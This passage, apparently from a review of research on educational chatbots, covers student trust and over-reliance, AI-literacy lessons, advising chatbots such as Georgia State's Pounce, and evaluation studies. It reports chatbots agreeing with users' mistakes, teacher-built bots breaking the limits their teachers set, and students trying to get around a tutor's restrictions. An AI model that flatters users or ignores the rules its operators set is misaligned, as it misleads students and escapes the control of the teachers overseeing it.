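In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) asked 116 French pupils about their attitudes to AI, including whether they considered ChatGPT's answers reliable, and then set them science problems to solve with a chatbot. The questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with the pupils' marks (0.01). No one had validated the questionnaire for 13-to-15-year-olds, so a better one might predict marks more accurately.

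Acceptance surveys help a university learn whether students will take up a new tool, but judging whether students use it sensibly requires studying how they rely on it.

### Calibrated trust in numbers

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Two students see all the answers and decide which to accept.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
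| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 6 (30%) |
| Answers accepted in total | 92 | 78 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 8 |
| Good decisions (right accepted, wrong rejected) | 80 | 86 |

Student A relies on the chatbot more, but student B's reliance is better calibrated. B is 60 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, compared with 15 points for A. A makes 80 good decisions, the same number as a student who accepts all 100 answers without reading them, so A's few rejections bring no overall gain.

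Students need to judge which of a chatbot's answers to trust, even if they know how often it is right. If a student knew that a chatbot was right 80% of the time and accepted 80 out of 100 answers at random, they would accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones on average. They would also reject 4 wrong answers, so only 68 of their 100 decisions would be good.

Being more cautious, B rejects four more right answers than A and may waste time on each, but B also accepts ten fewer wrong ones. B does better overall unless rejecting a right answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. For a question about an exam deadline, accepting a wrong answer is clearly the worse mistake.

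Over-reliance, a concern in a third of the papers that Al-Shamaileh and colleagues coded, can mean accepting a chatbot's wrong answers or letting it do the thinking. A student who copies correct solutions all term is right to trust the answers but may still fail the exam. Evidence for one kind of over-reliance doesn't establish the other, so a count that combines them is hard to interpret.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that research on the first kind has mostly used multiple-choice decisions with one correct option. These are easy to score, but students often ask a tutor questions that can have partly right answers.

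### Do learners notice a chatbot's errors?

Students rarely know which answers are wrong, so researchers measuring reliance usually plant the errors themselves. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built an introductory statistics chatbot that made specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and search the web. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

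Participants in a study led by Tiffany Li had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. The difference is very large, though some of it could reflect who was in each group because the study was quasi-experimental.

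Some participants checked a reply only if it clashed with what they already knew, which works badly for people who know little about the subject. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported errors correctly more often, so people's stated trust in a chatbot they have just used can be informative.

However, users don't report all their doubts. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of general users, participants reviewed responses with planted errors. When the AI asked no clarifying questions, they named the error in 38% of the faulty responses, said they had noticed it in 50%, and had at least suspected that something was wrong in 73%. Suspicion alone made little difference, since agreement was still 90% when participants only suspected a problem.

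School students often accept a chatbot's wrong answers too. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 final-year pupils in Estonia eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong solutions and rejected 28.5% of the right ones, and all but two accepted at least one wrong solution. The solutions came from GPT-4o in 2024. Current models would probably solve most such puzzles, but pupils will still meet plausible wrong answers like those in the experiment.

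*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an analysis of AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes obvious mistakes from convincing ones. A student faulted for writing €0.30 instead of 30 cents will probably be annoyed but not misled. But if the feedback leaves out that Spearman's correlation suits ranked data, a beginner has no reason to object and may learn the wrong rule.

This may also explain an odd result in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to receive no feedback or maths feedback that was never wrong, wrong half the time, or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was never wrong or always wrong gained significantly more than those with no feedback, but the researchers report no such gain for the half-wrong group. They suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors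 and thought harder, and those learners did spend more time and report more confusion. Students have less reason to become suspicious of a tutor that is only sometimes wrong, as real tutors are.

The study is weaker on what learners thought of the feedback, because its abstract contradicts itself. It reports that the always-wrong group found the feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but also that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

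Students can also rely on a chatbot too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses about 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for a quiz. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered incorrectly. In 14, they followed advice that was wrong (13 cases) or beside the point (1 case). (A note below the table gives 46 cases instead of 1 for the second group, but the percentages fit the smaller number.) The paper concludes that these students did not over-rely on AI, but that depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong. If it had been wrong only 20 times, for example, students would have followed its wrong advice 65% of the time.

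### Lessons in checking answers

If students accept wrong answers because they don't know how chatbots fail, teaching them about these failures should help. Puppart and Aru tested this with a short text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. About half of their pupils read the text, taking 4.3 minutes on average, while the others read only a general introduction.

| | Accepted right solutions | Accepted wrong solutions | Gap |
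|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction (17 pupils) | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Text on limitations (19 pupils) | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

Pupils who read about ChatGPT's limitations accepted fewer solutions, both right and wrong. The drop was larger for right solutions, and only that drop was statistically significant. The researchers excluded five participants who read the text in under 30 seconds, but removing the most careless readers should, if anything, have made the text look more effective. With so few pupils, the true effect on wrong solutions could still be fairly large in either direction.

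Clerc and colleagues tested a two-hour lesson for pupils in grades 8 and 9. The pupils learned how language models write text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, these pupils and a control group that had not attended the lesson each solved six science problems with a chatbot.

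Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and the pupils didn't know this. Pupils who had attended the lesson accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. The groups accepted complete prompts at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%), so the lesson didn't simply make pupils suspicious of all prompts.

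The lesson had a modest effect on the pupils' marks, which averaged 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3 in the control group. Both groups had a chatbot, so the marks don't show what pupils could do without one. Pupils scored higher after the lesson on telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They practised spotting incomplete questions, which is easier than spotting false answers.

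The school's timetable decided which classes attended the lesson, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The sample had 76 pupils who attended and 40 who did not, after the team left out 27 who missed the test and 19 who didn't finish all six problems. The analysis also treated pupils as independent even though whole classes attended or missed the lesson together, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, the experiment suggests that practice changes behaviour in a way that a few minutes of reading in Estonia did not.

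*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports that users' own mistakes carried over into the AI's replies, making both the advice and the users' final results worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced the direct copying of users' errors but did not stop errors from spreading. A student who writes "I think it's B" and gets agreement may reasonably feel that they have checked the answer, when the chatbot has only repeated it.

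*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that AI education should recalibrate trust, not increase it. The paper describes trust as rising and then falling with familiarity, and recommends bringing users into a "calibrated middle range". But trust is highest in the middle of such a curve, which doesn't mean that trust is accurate there. The paper's better evidence is a survey in which teachers who understood AI more deeply saw both more benefits and more concerns.

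### Does more transparency produce more trust?

Experiments have found that showing students more of how a chatbot works can raise their trust in it, lower it or leave it unchanged. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which students who received more information about an AI grader considered it more accurate but were no more willing to use it for homework or an exam.

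Trust also depends on how a chatbot supports its answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources led them to accept more correct and fewer incorrect ones. An explanation can make even a wrong answer sound better, while a source lets the reader check it. However, few students open the sources, as the previous sections described.

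Bo and colleagues tested the effect of telling students what a tutor was for. Some students saw its full instructions, others saw a short summary of its goals and limits, and the rest saw an unrelated text. Students who saw either disclosure expected more help from the tutor at first, but their ratings fell more after they used it (by 1.28 points, compared with 0.83 for students who saw the unrelated text). However, students who saw the full instructions gained less unwarranted confidence in their answers. A few took the list of restrictions as an invitation to get around them.

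The tutor also ended its replies to half of the students with a reminder to check its accuracy. Those students lost 0.05 marks on the hard question, while the others lost 0.14. The difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06), and both groups rated their trust about the same. Bo and colleagues recommend such reminders as an easy safeguard, but they expect the effect to wear off.

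A warning about errors can change how students use a tutor, even one that makes no errors. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports an experiment in which 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo used an error-free, rule-based maths tutor. One group saw a warning that the tutor could make mistakes, and the other saw only an instruction to read its messages carefully. The warned pupils asked for more hints (1.09 per step against 0.75), but the groups' error rates and times did not differ significantly. Distrust of the tutor does not easily explain the extra requests, and the researchers suggest that the pupils may have become less sure of themselves.

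Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot for science and maths. When it always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter answers helped learners notice logical errors, although they didn't consult other resources more often.

Lower trust is the right result when students trusted a chatbot too much. If a chatbot shows that it took an exam rule from last year's handbook, students should trust that answer less. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it can't help students tell good ones from bad. Suppose a chatbot gives 980 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a warning makes students who would have accepted them all reject a random 10%. They will avoid two errors and discard 98 correct answers. As chatbots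 become more accurate, students who respond this way will discard more correct answers for each error they avoid, and signals attached to particular answers will become more valuable.

Students also base their trust in a chatbot on their trust in people. Several students in the databases course said they would trust the tutor because the instructor had approved it, and one wanted a guarantee that the tutor, not the student, would be held responsible for any mistakes. An instructor who recommends a chatbot therefore vouches for its answers, perhaps without having tested them.

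### Human-like personas

A persona is the character that developers give a chatbot through features such as a name, face, voice or manner of speaking. In *Factors influencing acceptance and trust of chatbots in juvenile offenders' risk assessment training*, Raiche, Dauphinais and colleagues (2023) studied a chatbot with the persona of a young man on probation, shown as a 3D human avatar. At a Canadian university, 112 criminology students interviewed it to practise assessing the risk of reoffending. More than half were satisfied or very satisfied with the chatbot, and most were neutral or satisfied about its credibility and benevolence. Ratings varied with students' personal traits, especially self-efficacy (confidence in their own abilities), anxiety and neuroticism.

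All the students used the same avatar, so the study can't show whether a human face increased trust. Also, "credible" here means convincing as an offender, whereas students who find a statistics tutor credible believe what it tells them. To isolate the effect of a persona, researchers would have to give two groups the same answers, one with the character and one without it. The Tokyo experiment doesn't isolate the effect either, because both groups had the same fox-shaped guide, Maddox.

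How a chatbot communicates may affect trust more than how it looks. Li attributes the missed statistics errors to chatbots' eloquent, confident tone, which makes them seem competent. Clarifying questions, though helpful, may also make people less alert to errors. When the AI in *Is That Clear?* asked such questions first, participants reported 23% of the errors closely related to those questions and 37% of the others. People may assume that an AI that asked about a point has dealt with it properly, as they would with a careful colleague.

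*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI writing tool after learning what values it might have. Reminding users that a program could have a slant may encourage them to keep their own view, while a friendly chatbot with no stated slant may discourage this.

### Clear data policies and student satisfaction

Vallejo-Blanxart and Nicolas-Sans (2025) draw the most direct link between data transparency and student satisfaction with a chatbot. Their pilot, reported in *The role of generative AI chatbots in higher education*, involved 300 students and 120 staff at five European universities and compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek. They conclude that student satisfaction was strongly associated with transparent data policies and teaching value, more than with technical performance.

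The researchers give no coefficient for this association, and their other results don't support it well. Average satisfaction ranged from 3.5 for DeepSeek to 4.2 for Claude. The researchers gave each chatbot a point for each of four privacy features: use without a persistent identity, an anonymous mode, deletion controls and explicit consent. Claude and DeepSeek, which had the highest and lowest satisfaction, both scored two, while ChatGPT and Perplexity scored four. In the abstract, the researchers nonetheless name Claude and ChatGPT as having the best balance of clear teaching and privacy compliance.

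With only six products, changing one product's score could reverse a correlation. The score also records what reviewers found in settings menus and policy documents, which many students never read. The most relevant reported correlation points the other way, since technical scores rise almost in step with "psychological" scores, which cover engagement (*r* = 0.94).

The idea is plausible, and students may have said so in the interviews. Vallejo-Blanxart and Nicolas-Sans suggest that universities run a better test by comparing a chatbot that is anonymous by default with a version linked to students' accounts. If students were assigned to the versions at random, any difference in use or satisfaction could be attributed to how each version handles their data.

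## Chatbots that advise students on courses, money and deadlines

A chatbot that doesn't know who a student is can tell her the last day for dropping a course, but not whether she would lose a grant by doing so, because that depends on her own record. A university setting up an advisory chatbot has to decide how much of that record the program may read, and what happens when its answer is wrong.

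### From a question to an answer or a person

An advisory chatbot has to work out what the student is trying to decide and which facts the decision depends on, then look up those facts. It finds general rules in documents such as the academic calendar, course catalogue and financial aid pages. It finds facts about the student in the university's student information system, the database of enrolments, marks and payments. With both, it can write a reply that fits the student. If a fact is missing or the matter is delicate, it should pass the question to a member of staff.

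Some advising systems search only course documents. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) presents Syllabot, which helps students choose courses by retrieving passages from syllabuses. *SmartCourse* (2025) describes a system that also uses the student's transcript and four-year plan, so its suggestions can take into account courses the student has already taken.

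Chatbots also differ in how they involve staff. ARGObot, one of the systems that Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) compare in *AdvisorX*, emails an adviser to arrange an appointment when a student asks to talk to a person. Pounce, a text-message chatbot at Georgia State University in Atlanta, emails the student's question to staff and texts their reply back, so the student doesn't have to start again with someone new.

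Advice differs from tutoring in ways that affect trust. Much advice is easier to check, because a question such as the last day to drop a course has one answer, which the registrar can confirm. The stakes are also higher, since a student who misunderstands standard deviation can recover before the exam, while one who misses an aid deadline may lose the money. Students also have good reason to take the chatbot's replies as the university's word, because they appear on its website or under the name of its mascot.

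Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-4 recommended majors to undecided students and matched the human adviser's choice for a third of them. That figure doesn't show how often GPT-4 or the adviser was right, because this kind of advice has no known answer to check it against.

### Dropping a course while on financial aid

Suppose a student at an American university types, "Can I drop statistics?" She is taking 12 credits, of which statistics makes up 3. The rules and figures here are invented and simplified, but they resemble real ones:

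- Her grant is $3,000 a term for 12 credits and shrinks in proportion if she takes fewer.
- The university fixes the amount at the end of week two. A course she drops before then disappears from her record.
- She can withdraw until week ten, but the course then counts as attempted and not completed.
- To keep her aid next year, she must have completed at least 67% of the credits she has attempted. Before this term she had completed 14 out of 24.

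| What she does, if she passes her other courses | Grant this term | Credits completed | Aid next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and passes statistics | $3,000 | 26 of 36 (72%) | Yes |
| Drops it by week two | $2,250 | 23 of 33 (70%) | Yes |
| Withdraws later, or fails it | $3,000 | 23 of 36 (64%) | No |

A chatbot that searches only the academic calendar will tell a student that she can withdraw until week ten. That matches the calendar, but if she withdraws in week three, she could lose next year's financial aid. JAMN Bot's answers about postponing exams had a similar weakness.

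To do better, the program would need today's date, the aid rules, her current credits, her grant and her totals of attempted and completed credits, but not her name. In the United States, the student-records law described earlier would limit what a vendor could do with this information.

Even a chatbot with all these facts should suggest that she talk to her lecturer. Failing statistics would hurt her as much as withdrawing, so the decision depends on whether she can still pass, which her lecturer can judge better than a chatbot working from a database.

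### What the reviews cover

Reviews of administrative chatbots show that replies about courses, money and deadlines have rarely been checked. The 2024 preprint *Leveraging Chatbots for Effective Educational Administration* covers 54 studies from 2018 to 2023. In about three quarters of them, the chatbot answered frequently asked questions by text.

Only 57% of the studies named the source of the chatbot's data. Most of the named sources were institutional websites and documents, but about a tenth were social media accounts. A student who asks a chatbot about a fee or deadline would want to know which kind of source the answer came from.

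About 28% of the studies reported no evaluation. The share among all administrative chatbots may well be higher, because the reviewers kept only papers that had at least ten citations and scored well enough on a scale that gave points for describing an evaluation.

User questionnaires were the most common evaluation method, at 55.8%, while 23.3% used measures of accuracy such as precision and recall. These percentages are consistent with 24 questionnaires and 10 sets of accuracy scores out of 43 uses of a method. A questionnaire can't show whether a chatbot gave the right tuition deadline, but a staff member could quickly check.

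The review excluded studies of consultation and recommendation, yet its table of functions lists four chatbots under orientation and advising. It lists only one chatbot that notifies staff about questions it can't handle. The table's categories are a rough guide, since automated admissions includes a paper that, judging by its title, measures ChatGPT's performance on British admission tests.

The reviews include few studies of advising chatbots. In Okonkwo and Ade-Ibijola's 2021 review of educational chatbots, advisory uses made up 4% of the sample. *A Systematic Review of Conversational AI Chatbots in Academic Advising* (2024) covered advising specifically and included only 11 studies, from 2018 to 2022. Mittal and Sharma's *Automating University Administration* analysed 38 papers, but these were about administrative work such as admissions and enrolment.

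### The Georgia State trials and their replication

The best experimental evidence comes from chatbots that send text messages. An estimated 10% to 20% of Americans who finish high school intending to go to college don't enroll that autumn, a problem known as summer melt. Many get stuck on financial aid forms, loan papers or vaccination records.

In 2016 researchers tested whether Pounce could help. They randomly assigned half of 7,489 admitted Georgia State students, all of whom had agreed to receive texts, to receive its messages between April and August. Pounce used the university's records to send reminders only about tasks that a student had not finished. Students could text questions back, and Pounce replied from about 250 prepared answers, which grew to more than a thousand as staff dealt with new questions.

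Of the 7,489 students, 1,948 had already committed to Georgia State. Among these, 84.6% of the control group enrolled on time, and Pounce raised the rate by 3.3 percentage points. That is about a fifth of the committed students who would otherwise not have enrolled on time, although the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from roughly 0.2 to 6.4 points. Committed students who received messages from Pounce were also about 4 points more likely to submit a final transcript and 6 points more likely to complete loan counselling. Pounce had essentially no effect on enrolment among students who had not committed.

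The trial can't separate the effect of the reminders from that of the conversation. Committed students received 67 messages on average, but only three automatic answers to their questions, and more than 40% received none. Earlier programmes that sent text messages without AI had produced similar gains. The result is good evidence that timely reminders based on a student's own record help, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot's answers do.

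Nurshatayeva, Page and colleagues (2020), in *Proactive student support using artificially intelligent conversational chatbots*, repeated the experiment with 4,442 students at East Carolina University in 2018. They found no overall effect on enrolment, but 93% of the control group enrolled without the chatbot, which left little room for improvement. Students in the chatbot group were four percentage points more likely to accept a loan. Among students who were the first in their family to attend college, about a fifth of the sample, enrolment rose by three percentage points and loan acceptance by eight. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's service for judging education research, gave the trial its highest rating for design in its *WWC review of this study* (2021) and called the effect on enrolment indeterminate.

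Both trials count accepting a loan as a success. That may be right for a student who could not otherwise pay, but a loan is also a debt, and the university collects the tuition. Researchers at Georgia State calculated that the chatbot would cost up to about $53,000 a year and that the extra tuition would easily cover this. Students cannot learn of the university's financial interest from the mascot's cheerful texts.

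The second study was also meant to include Lenoir Community College in North Carolina, but the college had mobile numbers for only a small fraction of its incoming students. Its chatbot was not connected to the student database, so staff compiled lists by hand and could spend three to five hours on one round of messages. Courses began throughout the term and payment was due five days before each one, so a simple tuition reminder needed several versions.

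Georgia State later used the same technology inside courses. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in two large online courses, where a randomly chosen half of the students received two or three texts a week about due dates and missing work. If the chatbot had no suitable reply to a question, a teaching assistant answered it. Students who received the texts were four percentage points more likely to earn an A or B. In the microeconomics course, the texts raised women's final grades by seven points and did not change men's. The government course showed no such difference, so the result for women needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The texts had no detectable effect on students' other courses or on the following term.

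Neither enrolment trial asked students whether they trusted the chatbot or minded its use of their records. The closest measure is the share who opted out, 6% to 7% in each trial. In the course trials, 82% of those who answered a survey wanted to keep the chatbot. But the first trial enrolled only students who had already agreed to receive texts, so the most wary students may be missing. *Conditions Under Which College Students Can be Responsive to Text-based Nudging* (Page, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that such messages work best when they come from a trusted source, use data to stay relevant and concern well-defined tasks.

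### How often newer advisers get it right

Pounce sent replies that people had written or approved. Many newer advising chatbots use a language model to write their replies, and few researchers have measured how often those replies are correct.

The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) describes journalists' tests of community college chatbots. East Los Angeles College's chatbot named the wrong college president and gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office. When the journalists asked in Spanish whether enrolment required a Social Security number, it sent them to the registrar's office to update their number. Fresno City College's chatbot gave accurate information about free food only when the question contained a typo.

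The Los Angeles chatbot works from a library of prepared questions, which staff review once or twice a year. Santa Monica College uses a newer system that writes answers from the college's website with the help of ChatGPT. It handled most questions better, though at first it failed to mention the campus centre for mental health counselling. The journalists give examples but no error rates. Santa Monica's staff also work to keep the website current, since outdated pages would lead to wrong answers, just as an outdated library does in the older system.

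Academic studies of advising chatbots often test them on artificial material. Syllabot's developers generate their test questions automatically from the passages that the system searches. In the Warsaw tests described earlier, generated questions made the search look far better than students' own questions did. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a chatbot trained and tested on 2,676 conversations that another model had invented, with no real students or advisers. The paper treats this as a major limitation, and argues that good advising depends on factual reliability, not fluency. Kartholy (2025), in *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland*, scored replies for accuracy, relevance, personalisation and bias, but warns that the sample was small.

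### When advisers and students want a person

AdvisorX, built by Jiang and colleagues, gives a human adviser the final say on every reply. It adds any academic details in the student's message to a stored profile, rewrites the question to make sense on its own and filters out unrelated messages. It can then search university documents, a course database or the web, or ask the student for missing facts. The adviser receives a draft with a one-line summary, its sources and, if something is missing, a note that only the adviser sees. The adviser can edit the draft before sending it.

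Eight advisers at a private American university tried the system on four prepared questions and rated, out of 5, how willing they would be to let it handle each one. The question the documents answered directly scored 4.12, while a question about possibly failing a course scored 2.88. Most advisers thought the system's draft reply to the question about failing was accurate, but they wanted to speak to the student themselves. One said they would ask what problems the student had run into during the term before explaining any rules.

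The advisers also disliked hedging. Some marked replies as wrong for using words like "may", and they preferred the system to decline to respond when the documents didn't contain an answer. A human adviser can explain what "you may lose your grant" depends on, but a student reading it on a screen might take it as reassurance.

The study's accuracy ratings reflect the advisers' impressions, not measured error rates, and the faculty members among them were less familiar with detailed university policy. Five of the eight advisers rated AdvisorX 4 out of 5 for usefulness, and the other three were neutral. Before trying it, two had given AI advising in general the top mark, though with conditions. One of those two said that if an AI adviser were right 99% of the time, the remaining 1% would "make it completely useless for me."

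Checking every draft takes time, and people who monitor a reliable system tend to become less careful. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest that routine questions could skip the review, and they cite a study that classed 40% of common advising questions as answerable from institutional sources. However, it can be hard to recognise which questions are routine. For example, the answer to "Can I drop statistics?" may depend on the student's record as well as the calendar.

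*Trust, Technology, and the Human Touch*, a WGU Labs survey at an American online university, found that 76% of students preferred a person's help with complex matters. Only 65% knew how to get from a chatbot to a person, so about a third might be stuck with an unhelpful reply. An Indonesian student at Santa Monica College told The Markup that he finds the new chatbot a useful starting point but still relies on people or email for visa questions, because wrong guidance could put his status at risk.

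Some of this preference may have little to do with the quality of the answers. TUN's *Students Trust AI Chatbots Less Once They Know It’s AI, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which seven doctoral nursing students asked questions about statistics and each received answers from a professor, a graduate assistant and a chatbot, without knowing which was which. Their trust in the chatbot's answers fell once they learned the source. The sample was very small, and the students were asking for tutoring, not advice about money. But the result matters for a system like AdvisorX, because a student who receives an approved draft may think the adviser wrote it unless the university discloses how it was produced.

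### Who answers for a wrong reply

A wrong reply can have several causes. Staff may have left an old deadline on a web page, the vendor may have set up the search badly, or the language model may have misread the page, but the student sees only one chatbot with the university's name on it. California officials told The Markup that errors come from how colleges configure the tools and what information they supply, which puts much of the responsibility on the colleges.

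The best-known legal ruling comes from outside education. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and a dispute over a university place or a grant would raise other questions. But a university that blamed its chatbot would be making much the same argument.

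Compensation may not repair the damage from a chatbot's mistake. A university can often accept a late form if its own chatbot gave the wrong date, but it has much less freedom with government grants and student visas because it doesn't set the rules for them.

Having an adviser approve each reply makes it clear who is responsible, provided the adviser has time to read the drafts. A disclaimer telling students to confirm everything with the office takes less work, but it is little help when the office is closed and the deadline is midnight. A university could instead promise to honour what its chatbot says about the university's own deadlines. It would then need to keep a dated copy of each reply and let the student save one too, so that neither has to rely on memory if they disagree.

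## How educational chatbots are tested and why results are hard to compare

When a university says its statistics chatbot "works", it may mean that students liked it, that their marks rose or that its replies were correct. Each of these is tested differently, and a chatbot can do well on one test and badly on another. Few of the tests show whether students can see where an answer comes from or what happens to their messages.

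| Method | What it takes in | What it yields | Transparency or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | Students' ratings after use | Average scores for usefulness, ease or trust | Opinions only, and only if someone asks |
| Learning test | Marks with and without the chatbot | A difference in marks | Nothing |
| Conversation logs | Students' messages and the replies | Counts of requests, errors and kinds of help | Missing sources and personal details that students typed |
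| Graded answers | Replies scored by teachers or a model | Scores for correctness, teaching or support from sources | Citations, if the graders check them |
| Tutoring benchmark | A fixed set of problems or dialogues | A score for each model | Usually nothing |

### Questionnaires and learning tests

A class can complete a questionnaire in five minutes, but the answers are opinions, and students can be wrong about their own learning. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review, summarises a trial in which 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more, yet those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

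If students give the survey statement "I understand how the chatbot uses my data" an average of 4.2 out of 5, they feel informed, but researchers still have to check whether they actually know how the chatbot uses their data.

A learning test compares the marks of students who had the chatbot with those of students who did not. The result depends heavily on whether students can use the chatbot during the test. In a Turkish trial with about 1,000 high-school students, also in the Stanford review, a plain GPT-4 chatbot raised marks in practice sessions. When the students then took an exam without it, their marks were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. A version with teaching safeguards mostly avoided this loss.

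Results also depend on when students are tested. Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, but did worse than the comparison group on a surprise test 45 days later.

The test can also favour the chatbot. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examines the outcome measures behind two recent meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). The concerns it raises include tests that researchers wrote for their own experiment and tests that match the chatbot's lessons too closely. If a chatbot drills students on ten formulas and the test asks only for those ten, it will understate what students who studied the whole chapter learned.

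None of these tests would detect a privacy problem, because students could learn a lot from a tutor that sends every message to a company they have never heard of.

### Conversation logs and StudyChat

Logs record what students did with a chatbot, which they may not remember or admit in a questionnaire. *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025) contains logs from an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where students could freely use a copy of ChatGPT, built by the researchers, on programming assignments. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, with no course materials and a single instruction, "You are a helpful assistant." Of the 295 students enrolled over two semesters, 203 agreed to take part, and their 2,214 conversations contain 16,851 student messages.

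Another model, GPT-4.1, sorted the messages into kinds, such as conceptual questions and requests for code. Students who asked about concepts or wanted help with code tended to get better marks, while those who had the chatbot write their reports did worse on exams. The evidence for these links is not strong. Adding counts of eight broad kinds of message to a prediction based on earlier marks explained about seven more percentage points of the variation on average, but the gain was not statistically significant for any assessment. The links may also arise because stronger students ask more conceptual questions.

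Lee, Park and colleagues in South Korea used these public logs for a different question in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026). They had a language model rate 14,637 of the chatbot's replies by how much work they left to the student. It classed 55% as complete solutions, 40% as explanations and 0.3% as hints. Its ratings matched human labels for about three quarters of a test sample. It mistook solutions for explanations far more often than the reverse, so the true share of solutions is probably higher.

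Logs like these can show whether replies named a source and what personal details students typed. They don't show which companies received a copy.

### EduWild and the failures of teachers' own chatbots

StudyChat covers one chatbot on one course, while *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots. College teachers set up these chatbots during a nine-week online course on AI, using Playlab, a non-profit platform where they write a chatbot's instructions in ordinary language. The researchers analysed the 900 conversations in which the intended users, mostly students, talked to 35 chatbots that teachers had released.

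Each conversation comes with the teacher's instructions, so the researchers could judge a chatbot against what its teacher wanted. They listed 29 kinds of failure. Two researchers coded 45 conversations separately, with a kappa of 0.71, and then settled their differences. GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached a kappa of 0.85 against the agreed labels, coded the rest.

| Failure | Share of the 900 conversations |
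|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | 53.8% |
| Did not explain its role or what it could do | 33.4% |
| Gave too much information for the student or task | 27.1% |
| Asked several questions at once | 21.1% |
| Broke a limit set by the teacher | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |

An accuracy test would have caught only the incorrect content. Checking whether a chatbot explains its role comes closest to measuring transparency, because a student who doesn't know what a chatbot is for will have trouble judging when to stop using it.

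The percentages give every conversation equal weight, and five chatbots account for 56.4% of the conversations, so a few badly configured chatbots could strongly affect the results. The teachers had also signed up for a course on AI, and teachers who never took one may do worse.

The team then wrote extra instructions to prevent these six failures and tested them with 200 American college students recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each student played an intended user and chatted with one of ten chatbots, either in its original form or with the extra instructions. The average number of failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49. However, the modified chatbots gave away answers early more often (in 9.8% of conversations, compared with 6.0%) and still skipped required steps in 32% of conversations. The same model judged the results, and the team did not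 measure what the students learned.

A teacher who tries out a chatbot before releasing it will miss many of its problems. In *EduWild*, the typical chatbot author ended a conversation after 1.3 minutes, while students and other intended users stayed for 3.2 minutes. Authors also know what the chatbot should do next, so they may not be confused when it skips a step.

### Graders, benchmarks and simulated students

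Graders can score a chatbot's replies without students, as the team behind JAMN Bot did with its exam-deferral answers. Teachers used to do most of this work, and language models now do a growing share. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) presents a toolkit that lets users compare tutors' replies using ratings from GPT-5, a judge model called Prometheus or a model trained for the purpose. The same reply can get different scores in papers that use different judges.

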